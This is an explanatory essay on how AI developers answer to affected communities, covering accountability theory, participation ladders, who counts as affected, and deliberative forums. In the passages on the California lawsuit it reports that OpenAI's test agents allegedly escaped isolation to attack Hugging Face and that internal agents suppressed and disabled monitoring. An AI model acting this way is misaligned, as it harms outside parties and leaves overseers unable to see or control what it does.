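# Public accountability of AI developers to affected communities, and the limits of deliberative oversight

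## What it means for an AI developer to be publicly accountable

Public accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question the actor, judge its conduct and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a panel of citizens or the public itself. Scholars of government developed the idea for ministers and public agencies. It applies less neatly to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability, because firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic are private and unelected. Yet their decisions about what their models will refuse to do, how long to test them and when to release them have far-reaching effects. An affected community is any group whose interests those decisions change, whether or not its members use the product.

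### Bovens's definition

"Accountability" is partly a term of praise, which makes it easy to claim. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue (a standard for how officials and organisations ought to behave) from accountability as a mechanism (an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account). A company may have the virtue, at least by its own description, even if no forum can hold it to account.

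Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, sets out seven conditions for accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on how to tell whether European Union bodies are subject to it. There is (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has (2) an obligation (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct. The forum can (5) pose questions and (6) pass judgement, and the actor (7) may face consequences.

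Several familiar activities fail this test. A press release addresses no particular forum. Publishing information is transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability, because no specific body has to scrutinise what is published. Asking for people's views beforehand is participation, whereas accountability concerns past conduct, although actors who expect a hostile hearing often change course in advance. The obligation to give an account can be legal, but Bovens also accepts informal and self-imposed obligations such as voluntary audits, so an AI company could meet this condition without a statute.

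Scholars have disagreed about the last condition, the possibility of sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because this possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He then replaces "sanctions" with the broader "consequences" to include ombudsmen who cannot punish anyone but still win redress. A third party can also impose the consequences, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

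Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in clause 61 of Magna Carta. The barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could take a complaint to the king and claim immediate redress. The twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun reads as military force. Without that power, the barons could still have complained to the king but could not have forced him to act.

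### A model release, part by part

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it had first offered a preview to a limited set of partners because the US government wanted to assess the model's capabilities.

The actor here is OpenAI, but it is harder to say who within OpenAI should answer for a model. Some staff train it, others test it, and executives approve the launch. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: hold the organisation liable as a whole, make its head answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by their own contribution. Courts often hold the organisation liable. A developer could ease the problem by naming in advance who is responsible for a release decision and who has authority to stop the release.

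Many different forums could hold an AI developer to account, and they apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. US officials asked Anthropic to restrict two models because their cyber capabilities could affect national security. A court applying consumer law looks for deception. A translator whose trade a model undercuts also has an interest in its release, but no obvious place in either process.

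Developers carry out their duty to explain mainly through system cards, which are published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They also publish broader accounts, such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, which covers containment during research, monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. These documents are addressed to the general public, so no forum can send them back as inadequate. In some places, the law imposes a firmer duty. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and advisers to the governor want to cut that to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

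Questioning, judgement and consequences are easier to see in a lawsuit against OpenAI that concerns testing more than release. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over an attack in July on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. He alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, software systems that use models and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the intrusion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that his office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. A reader of a system card has no comparable power to demand answers. Even a subpoena may not be enough to get them, since the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR in a statement that the company had engaged constructively and that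 the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

A San Francisco court will now decide the case, and the state's claims remain allegations until it rules. Bonta wants binding orders, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per proven violation for each of two defendants. The penalties could be trivial. They would total $400,000 if the court counted one violation per defendant for each of the 80 incidents mentioned in the complaint, though a different way of counting could produce far more. The orders and the surrender of profits seem likely to be the heavier consequences. California currently has no power to halt a dangerous model immediately. The Governor of California's office proposed such a power in the same week, in *Governor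 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but it requires legislation, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports.

Timing is also awkward, because a forum that looks back over four months may be judging a model its developer has already replaced. By the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the new models Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *AI #195*.

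### Answerability, and people with no contract, vote or share

Answerability is a duty to explain that gives the listener no power to impose consequences. A developer has been answerable if it holds a public meeting and answers every question fully, even if it then releases the model exactly as planned. Kun argues that without a sanction there is no accountability in such cases, because a powerful actor can decline to take part.

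Having to answer publicly may affect an organization even when few people act on what it discloses. Bovens notes that school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The comparison makes AI developers seem more accountable than they are, though, because independent inspectors wrote those reports against common benchmarks, whereas a developer writes its own system card.

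Some groups already have more than answerability. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Shareholders in a listed company generally receive audited accounts, can sue over misleading statements and often have a vote. Customers have a contract and can switch to another supplier. Regulators have whatever powers a statute gives them. These relationships don't necessarily serve anyone else. For example, a shareholder may count a delayed release as a failure when the people exposed to the model's risks would have welcomed the delay.

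People outside these relations usually have no contract, vote or share. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. The owners of that data had chosen to deal with Hugging Face, whether or not they also dealt with OpenAI. Neighbours of a data centre and workers whose jobs a model changes are in a similar position. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, proposes calling them "rights-holders" instead of "stakeholders", on the grounds that AI materially affects their lives, often without their knowledge or consent.

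Bovens calls accountability to groups such as affected communities "social accountability", and he is doubtful about it because the power to judge and sanction is often missing, and there may be no clearly defined body for the actor to report to and debate with. His democratic reason for valuing accountability is also hard to apply to companies. Citizens delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers and agencies, and accountability runs back along the same chain, but no such chain leads to an AI developer. His other two reasons, that accountability checks concentrations of power and makes organisations learn from their errors, apply to developers without much difficulty.

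### Arnstein's ladder

Developers who want to involve the public tend to begin by informing and consulting people. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its Model Cities programme, explained why this might give the public little influence. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result.

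| Rung | Kind of participation | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Citizen control | Citizen power |
| 7 | Delegated power | Citizen power |
| 6 | Partnership | Citizen power |
| 5 | Placation | Tokenism |
| 4 | Consultation | Tokenism |
| 3 | Informing | Tokenism |
| 2 | Therapy | Nonparticipation |
| 1 | Manipulation | Nonparticipation |

Arnstein classes both informing and consultation as tokenism. She thought either could be a legitimate step, and that informing people of their rights and options was perhaps the most important first one, but she objected to stopping there. Information often comes late and flows only from officials to the public. Consultation gives people a hearing but no assurance that anyone will act on what they say, and it lets officials show that they consulted the public even if nothing changes.

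She illustrates the point with a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives objected, a city official replied with a long technical explanation about land costs. Most residents did not understand it, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed within the budget.

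*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar findings from the AI industry, based on interviews with twelve people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, about involving the public in their work. According to the paper, participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. It was also expensive and scattered across teams, and nobody had much incentive to be open about it. The sample is small, and the interviews ended in January 2023, so they don't cover what developers have tried since. The paper also describes a later adaptation of the ladder to data and AI, which places model cards, short published descriptions of a model, at the level of informing. System cards seem to belong there too.

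Arnstein admitted that her eight-rung ladder is a simplification, that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. Another limit is that the ladder measures how much power people have but not how well they would use it. A randomly chosen group with full control over a model release would be on the top rung even if its members had spent only ten minutes on the question.

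### What deliberation is supposed to add

Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about a question, exchange reasons with others who see it differently, and then reach a judgement. It is meant to show what people would think after looking into the matter together, whereas an opinion poll records what they already think. Organisers often use a mini-public, a small group drawn by lot to resemble a population.

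Deliberative theorists, as Groves and colleagues summarise them, tie public participation to legitimacy, accountability and political autonomy. The legitimacy argument is roughly that a decision other people must live with needs a justification they could accept. The losing side in a vote learns only that it was outnumbered. If its members have raised objections and heard a reply, they at least know the reasons for the outcome and have had a chance to change it. Bovens claims more cautiously that processes in which officials explain themselves and citizens ask questions can promote acceptance of authority, but he leaves this effect out of his criteria for assessing accountability because it is hard to evaluate.

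A company might also want acceptance as an end in itself. The argument from legitimacy works only if the discussion can change the decision. If it cannot, deliberation is a more thoughtful version of consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and it lets the developer say that it considered all sides.

The other claim is that deliberation improves judgement. Arnstein offers some support for this. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods kept reporting that mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could ask for. She argues that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the women had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Discussion can bring out such options and pool knowledge that no single participant has. For example, a nurse may know how patients use a chatbot at night, and a teacher may know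 how pupils get around its restrictions. People who must defend a view to someone who disagrees may also notice its weak points. But discussion cannot supply facts that no participant has, and if the briefing material is wrong, participants may reach the wrong conclusion even after careful discussion.

### Consultation, disclosure and contestation

Affected people can reach a developer by three main routes, each of which depends on the others. Consultation means asking for their views before someone else makes a decision. Disclosure means giving outsiders information about a system, a decision or an incident. Contestation means challenging a decision through a channel that can change or correct it.

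Data centres show how missing information weakens consultation. IHRB reports that residents facing higher utility costs and water stress often say companies consulted them but did not listen. It adds that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that shield the energy and water figures of individual data centres from communities, researchers and journalists. Without these figures, residents can still say that they fear for their water supply, but they will struggle to argue about how much water a given site should draw.

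Disclosure can inform people without giving them a remedy. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a report acknowledging that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems. A reader who thought the test reckless could learn a good deal from the report, but it gave them no way to correct the decision or repair the damage. The report became more useful when California, which had legal powers to act, drew on OpenAI's disclosures for its complaint.

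A remedy is of little use to people who do not know that anything has happened. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, the public had no notice of more than 50. Some or all of these may have harmed nobody outside the company, but any outsider who was harmed would have had no reason to look to OpenAI. Contestation also requires a standard to appeal to, and consultation is one way to choose that standard.

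### Complexity and access

AI systems are hard to understand, which hampers all three routes. Kun writes that much of today's AI is a black box whose inner workings escape even professionals, let alone lawyers, politicians and the general public. A panel that questions a developer may therefore be like the residents in Providence, who received an answer but could not tell whether it was a good one. The federal observers, who understood the budget, could see through the official's explanation, and the residents would have done better with an adviser of their own.

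Advisers are less help with claims that nobody outside the company can check, such as how many times agents escaped their test environment, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it describes and ran them on the model it released. Even an expert would need to see logs and systems that the developer controls. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Bonta calls the true extent of the company's violations "unknown" and blames its lack of transparency. He also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which suggests that the developer's records may be incomplete too.

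Independent auditors can examine AI systems more closely, though usually on the developer's terms. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relations with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. The governor's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning the auditors itself.

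## Deciding who is affected and who speaks for them

Before a developer can consult or answer to an affected community, somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Political theorists face a similar question about who should have a vote in elections, which they call the boundary problem. A national electoral roll is little help to a company whose decisions affect people in many countries. Even with an agreed list of affected groups, only a few hundred people at most can usually take part in a serious discussion, so somebody also has to choose who will speak for the rest.

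### The all-affected principle

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all, and credits its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but saw that it had odd results. People in the same city have different stakes in schools and in zoning, so the electorate might have to change with every decision. People who pay more tax might deserve more votes. Dahl also saw some wisdom in a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

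Dahl had governments in mind, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's book also apply the principle to other decision-makers, such as companies. Fung and Gray's example is Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The climate improves in some countries and worsens in others, and people abroad have no democratic way to influence him. A company that releases a powerful AI model raises much the same problem, though it faces more regulation than the billionaire.

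The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most demanding form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Suppose a council wants the residents affected by a new road to choose its route. It can't tell who they are until it knows the route, and the route depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this circle by including everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He explains in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that almost every decision has some possible outcome that would probably affect almost anyone. Taken strictly, the principle therefore leads to a worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

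The same reasoning applies to a developer. If its managers meet to discuss a new chatbot feature, the affected people seem to be the feature's users. But the managers could have put other options on the agenda that would affect many more people, such as cancelling the model or letting anyone download it.

Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest at stake would vote at random and so wouldn't change the result. This assumes that people vote purely on their interests, and he accepts that including unaffected people is a problem if they vote in some other way. Many people have opinions about AI that go well beyond their own interests. His argument also doesn't apply to a panel with a fixed number of seats, where a seat for someone with little at stake leaves one fewer for someone with a lot at stake.

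People who are not yet born can't vote. Goodin suggests that guardians could represent them, as guardians do for young heirs, but a guardian has to know the absent person's interests and be willing to act on them.

He rejects the main alternative, which is to accept existing communities and ask only how they should govern themselves. On that view, nobody could have objected on democratic grounds to an electorate that excluded women or the working class. A developer would make a similar mistake if it treated its customers as the whole affected community because it already had contracts with them.

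### Narrower tests

A **stake test** includes people only if a decision affects something important to them. Mark Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases inclusion on essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A translator who loses her livelihood would probably qualify, while someone who finds AI-written adverts irritating would not.

Another version of the stake test gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare several ways to weight votes. One weights each person's vote in each decision by their stake in it. Another, which they credit to Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them spread it across decisions as they like, so nobody else has to measure their stake. Stakes are hard to measure because there is no obvious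 scale for comparing a lost job with a small chance of catastrophe. A developer that did the measuring could also choose a scale that suited it.

A **subjection test**, or all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people who have to obey a rule. This can include people outside the national electorate. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin points out that states apply some of their laws to foreigners abroad, such as those who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. Applied to a developer, the test includes users, who have to accept its terms of service and work within the limits it sets on its models. It leaves out people who are harmed without being subject to any rule. The Hugging Face customers whose datasets OpenAI's agents allegedly reached would not have qualified, because the agents imposed no rule on them.

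A **serious-harm test** includes anyone whom a decision exposes to a significant risk of severe harm. It suits decisions about dangerous capabilities, because a hospital that depends on vulnerable software would count as affected before any attack. But it leaves out users who want a chatbot to treat their religion fairly, and patients who might benefit from an earlier release. It also depends on risk estimates, and the developer may hold most of the evidence for them.

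None of these tests seems good enough to use alone. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire that gives reason to investigate when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. A developer could use the principle this way to check whom its consultation had missed, without organising a worldwide vote.

### The groups a frontier developer affects

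IHRB's list of rights-holders includes communities that host infrastructure, workers in data supply chains, end users and people exposed to wider risks. A fuller list for a frontier developer would have at least eight groups. The last column of the table below shows how many of them a subjection test would miss.

| Group | One interest at stake | Do the developer's rules bind them? |
|---|---|---|
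| Users | Getting accurate answers to medical questions | Yes |
| Non-users | Fair treatment when an employer screens their job application with a model | No, though the employer's rules may |
| Data workers, who label examples or rate answers | Pay, and protection from disturbing material | Often, through a contractor |
| Authors of training material | Control over whether a company trains on their work | No |
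| Displaced workers | Income while they look for other work | No |
| Neighbours of data centres | The cost of electricity | No |
| Owners of computers that AI agents reach | The security of their files | No |
| People in countries without influence over the developer | Safeguards that work in their own language | Only if they use the product |

The affected groups overlap. In a single year, a translator in Nairobi might use a chatbot, rate its answers for a contractor and lose clients to it.

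Some affected people are hard to identify. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, note that companies train generative models on data people supplied for other purposes, and that the sources of data in complex systems are difficult to trace. This makes it impractical to ask every person for consent. Kyi and colleagues propose that a randomly chosen assembly decide whether to consent on behalf of everyone concerned, though the design is speculative and untested. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, argue that communities should share in governing AI because they produce the data on which it depends.

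Other people, like Hugging Face's customers, may learn that they are affected only after something has happened. A developer can't know who future victims will be, but it can consult people in a similar position, such as the operators of widely used online platforms.

Forums are harder to find for people whose governments have little influence over the developer. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for such assemblies.

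### Lotteries, representatives, open calls and user panels

Choosing panel members by lot gives people a chance to take part even if they belong to no organisation and would never have thought of writing to an AI company. It also makes it harder for a developer to fill the panel with its supporters. But Kyi and colleagues report that such panels exclude people with a personal or professional interest in the matter. Applied strictly to AI, this rule could exclude the translators and data workers with the most at stake. They could instead give evidence to the panel, but they would then have no part in its judgement.

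Organised representatives, such as unions, authors' societies and residents' associations, can follow an issue for years, hire experts and negotiate. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, in which a company makes enforceable commitments on matters such as local jobs and environmental protection. A panel that disbands after two weekends cannot enforce such commitments. IHRB adds that these agreements depend heavily on a community's capacity and bargaining power, which vary a lot. Representatives may also have interests of their own, and some groups, such as people who don't use chatbots, have no organisation to represent them.

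An open call, which lets anyone respond, is cheap and can turn up problems the organisers had not thought of. But people with spare time and strong opinions are more likely to reply, so the number of responses is a poor guide to how common a view is. Organisers can combine an open call with a lottery. Kyi and colleagues mention a 2024 German panel on disinformation whose randomly selected members also worked with contributions from thousands of people online.

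User panels are the easiest for a company to set up, because it already has its customers' contact details. Users know how a product behaves in daily life, so it makes sense to ask them about a chatbot's tone, but they are a poor choice for a decision about where to build a data centre. Mushkani and colleagues put user surveys and feedback forms on the lowest of four tiers of participation, where people have little influence over a model and weak means of redress.

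### Stratified sampling and quotas

A simple lottery can produce an unbalanced panel by chance. Stratified sampling reduces this risk by dividing the population into groups and drawing a set number of people at random from each. British Columbia used this method for its Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform (2003), which considered how the province should elect its legislature. The assembly had one man and one woman from each of 79 electoral districts, 158 people in all, drawn from those who came to selection meetings. This guaranteed a balance of men and women and a spread across the province, but not a balance of income, education or ancestry.

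Adding more characteristics soon creates more strata than the panel has seats. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and ten regions make 400 strata. Organisers therefore often set a separate quota for each characteristic. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a panel of 40 that must include between 19 and 21 women.

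Organisers usually start by inviting a random sample of people, typically 10,000 to 30,000 according to Kyi and colleagues, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A computer program then selects a panel from this pool to meet quotas for characteristics such as education. Without quotas, groups that volunteer more readily, such as college graduates, would take too many seats.

Quotas make the panel look more like the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If few people without a degree volunteer, each of them must have a better chance than a graduate. Flanigan and colleagues examined ten real panels and found that an older selection program made the chances much more unequal than the quotas required. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03%.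 Their own program, Leximin, raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, and gave everyone at least 2.6%.

Because volunteers report their own characteristics, someone might falsely claim one that few others have to improve their chance of being selected. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) discusses a method called Minimax, which makes the highest selection chance among volunteers as low as possible. This should reduce the benefit of lying.

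Quotas can't correct for characteristics that nobody has recorded. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* notes that stratified panels still attract people who are more interested and available than average. Paying for childcare and lost income helps with availability. To deal with differences in outlook, Kyi and colleagues suggest that assemblies on data consent should also stratify by attitudes to privacy. A developer could likewise stratify by attitudes to AI and reserve seats for people who never use it.

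### Small groups on a random panel

If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, each person drawn at random has a 1 − *p* chance of not belonging to it. The chance that a panel of *n* people includes nobody from the group is therefore (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming a simple lottery in which everyone invited accepts.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no members on a panel of 100 | Chance of no members on a panel of 503 |
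|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 60% |

In November 2025, 503 people took part in a forum on AI agents that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with six companies (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*). They all came from the United States or India, though Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls them a representative sample. A data worker living in Kenya, for example, could not have been selected. If half the participants came from each country, a group that made up 1% of one country's population would also have had about an 8% chance of having no members in that country's half.

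Having one or two members is only a small improvement over having none. On a panel of 100, a 1% group has a 37% chance of exactly one member and an 18% chance of exactly two. If 60% of the group oppose a policy, a single member has a 40% chance of supporting it, which would give the panel the wrong impression of the group. Two members would both oppose it only 36% of the time, disagree 48% of the time, and both support it 16% of the time.

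After the first 158 draws for the British Columbia assembly, the organisers decided that Aboriginal people needed a clear presence, which the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform described as a matter of credibility and good faith. The provincial cabinet approved two more members (*Citizens' Assembly request approved*, 2003), and the organisers drew them from the original random list. Both turned out to be Nisga'a (*Citizens' Assembly gets last members*, 2003). Either could raise a concern that nobody else in the room had considered, but together they could not show how common it was among the province's other First Nations.

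Estimating a group's opinion to within about 10 percentage points, at a 95% confidence level, requires a sample of roughly 96 members. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a panel that mirrored the population would need about 9,600 people to include that many of them.

In oversampling, the cheaper solution, organisers recruit more members of a small group than its share of the population would justify. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains that pollsters then weight the overall results so that each of the extra respondents counts for less. Pew warns that oversampling can still be difficult and costly.

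The loss of precision can be modest. If 100 of 503 seats went to a 1% group, the margin of error for that group would be about 10 points. After weighting, the margin for the whole population would grow only from about 4.4 to 4.8 points. But weighting can't undo the group's effect on the discussion, where it would make up a fifth of the people in the room and could change many other members' minds. In a weighted final vote, each of its members would count for about one twenty-fifth as much as anyone else, which is hard to reconcile with treating participants as equals. It may be better to report the group's views separately. Kyi and colleagues go further, suggesting that historically marginalised groups may need to make their own collective decisions.

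A large subgroup isn't necessarily representative either. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* warns against assuming that the 5,157 blood donors in one survey's 2024 edition represent blood donors in general. Among the crime victims in that survey's sample, 13.5% were Black, compared with 26% in FBI figures. Oversampling data workers by recruiting through one large contractor could cause a similar problem.

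### An atlas of participatory AI projects

There is no complete record of who has taken part in decisions about AI. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 projects that claim to involve affected people or frontline practitioners. Mushkani started from an existing collection of 95 projects by Magaña and Shilton and added others found through keyword searches, links from known organisations and sources such as public registers of algorithms. To qualify, a project needed an identifiable AI component and public documentation of how participants could influence decisions about it. He excluded projects that only collected people's data or whose only evidence was a press release without details.

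The United States has 35 of the projects, the United Kingdom 16, Canada 13 and Kenya 7. These four countries account for 71 of the 131, or 54%. Mushkani counts only 38 projects in North America, although the US and Canadian figures add up to 48. The gap may come from projects that span several regions, which he counts separately.

He also recorded the stages at which people took part. A project can appear in more than one row.

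| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

People helped to define the problem in almost two-thirds of the projects, but seldom took part while developers were building or training the model. Choices made during training can be expensive to reverse, so a group that first sees a finished model may have little chance of changing the data behind it, though it can object to how the model behaves.

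Mushkani warns that the atlas does not cover every project. The searches relied mainly on English- and German-language websites, so a project that a community in Peru documented only in Spanish or Quechua could easily be missing. Public registers and organisations with communications staff are easier to find than informal local work, and some groups keep quiet for their own safety. The high counts for Europe and North America therefore reflect better documentation as well as any real difference in activity. Mushkani also grades the evidence on a three-level scale, giving 98 projects the highest grade and 25 the lowest.

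His inclusion rules left out exercises that gave participants no influence over decisions, so the count of only six public consultations doesn't show that consultation is rare. The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work. Many organisations in those fields probably use models trained by others, so the low figures for training and development are weak evidence about how often frontier developers involve the public at those stages.

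## Running a public deliberation on a developer's choices

A panel that resembles the population can still give a poor answer if its members know little about the question or hear only one side of it. Several AI companies have tried to avoid this by backing a deliberative poll, in which a mini-public answers a survey, learns about and discusses an issue, then answers the survey again. Organisers usually also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to see whether opinions would have changed anyway.

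The main examples come from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers a forum about chatbots that Meta held with the lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. A second report with the same title (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025) covers a successor in five other countries. In November 2025 the lab ran the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. That month it also ran an event with Meta alone about AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab) describes a deliberation about legislation that the lab held in October 2025.

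| Forum | Date | People who deliberated | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | 1,108 |
| Meta, AI agents | 2024 | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 |
| AI legislation | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 |
| Industry-Wide Forum, AI agents | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | No figure in the lab's announcement |
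| Meta, AI wearables | November 2025 | 319 in the United States | No figure in the lab's report |

### The remit

The remit is the set of questions that participants will discuss, so whoever writes it also decides what is left out. Meta's 2023 forum asked what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. Chang and colleagues group its 38 proposals under twelve questions, such as whether a chatbot should tell people it is a bot, whether it should draw on their past conversations, and whether they should be allowed to use it for a romantic relationship. These are real product decisions, but they all presuppose that the chatbot is on the market. None of the twelve questions is about whether to release a model or how long to test it first.

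A narrow remit can still be sensible. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues recalled asking members of the public about the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The exercise lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Another practitioner found that people gave much clearer feedback when a product team had specific goals for the conversation.

A remit that is too narrow will leave an obvious option off the list. At the wearables forum, participants considered who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. They could support leaving the decision to users, companies, governments or the AI assistant on the glasses, or having no rules at all. No proposal gave a say to bystanders whom the glasses might record, although participants kept raising bystanders' privacy. The proposals on recording were also in the first person ("I should control when AI is processing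 my environment"), so participants were asked to think as owners of the glasses.

### Recruitment and the first survey

An organiser can recruit quickly from an existing survey panel or contact people at random, which is slower but reaches some who would never join a panel. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov used its own online panels, which people choose to join, in four countries that Meta had picked. It interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept 1,502 back as a control group. Of those invited, 39% took part, or about 9% of everyone YouGov interviewed.

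YouGov then weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants were highly representative and that the results apply to the general population. That seems too strong, because weighting can't correct for enthusiasm about technology, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

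The organisers could check for this problem by comparing the attitudes of those who came with the attitudes of the 10,868 who weren't interested, because everyone YouGov interviewed had answered the first survey. A large gap would suggest that the forum had attracted an unusual group. Comparing participants with the control group is less revealing, because the people in the control group had volunteered too.

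The first survey has to come before any briefing, because it is meant to record what people think without help. The organisers also have to settle the wording by then, since changing it later would spoil the before-and-after comparison. One proposal at the wearables forum was that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public "based on social norms and expectations". The equivalent proposals for companies and governments had no such reassuring phrase. The proposal to let people decide was the most popular before and after discussion, and might well have been without the phrase, but the uneven wording makes its lead harder to interpret.

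### Briefing materials

Participants need information to discuss the proposals, and somebody has to choose it. For both the chatbot and wearables forums, an advisory committee vetted the written materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers also made video versions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab names some of the people who checked the materials for the Industry-Wide Forum. They came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group; two Indian academic institutions; and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input to AI.

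Knowing the vetters' names lets a reader ask how independent they were. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the organisation as convening the forum with the lab and the six companies, so it was checking the materials for an event it was helping to run. It may have done this well, but a vetter with no part in the event, such as a union or a consumer group, would have been more convincing.

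For the wearables forum, the lab also offered a chatbot that answered questions using only the briefing materials, and 56.5% of participants tried it. This restriction kept the chatbot from introducing unvetted claims, but participants who suspected the materials had left something out could not use the chatbot to find it.

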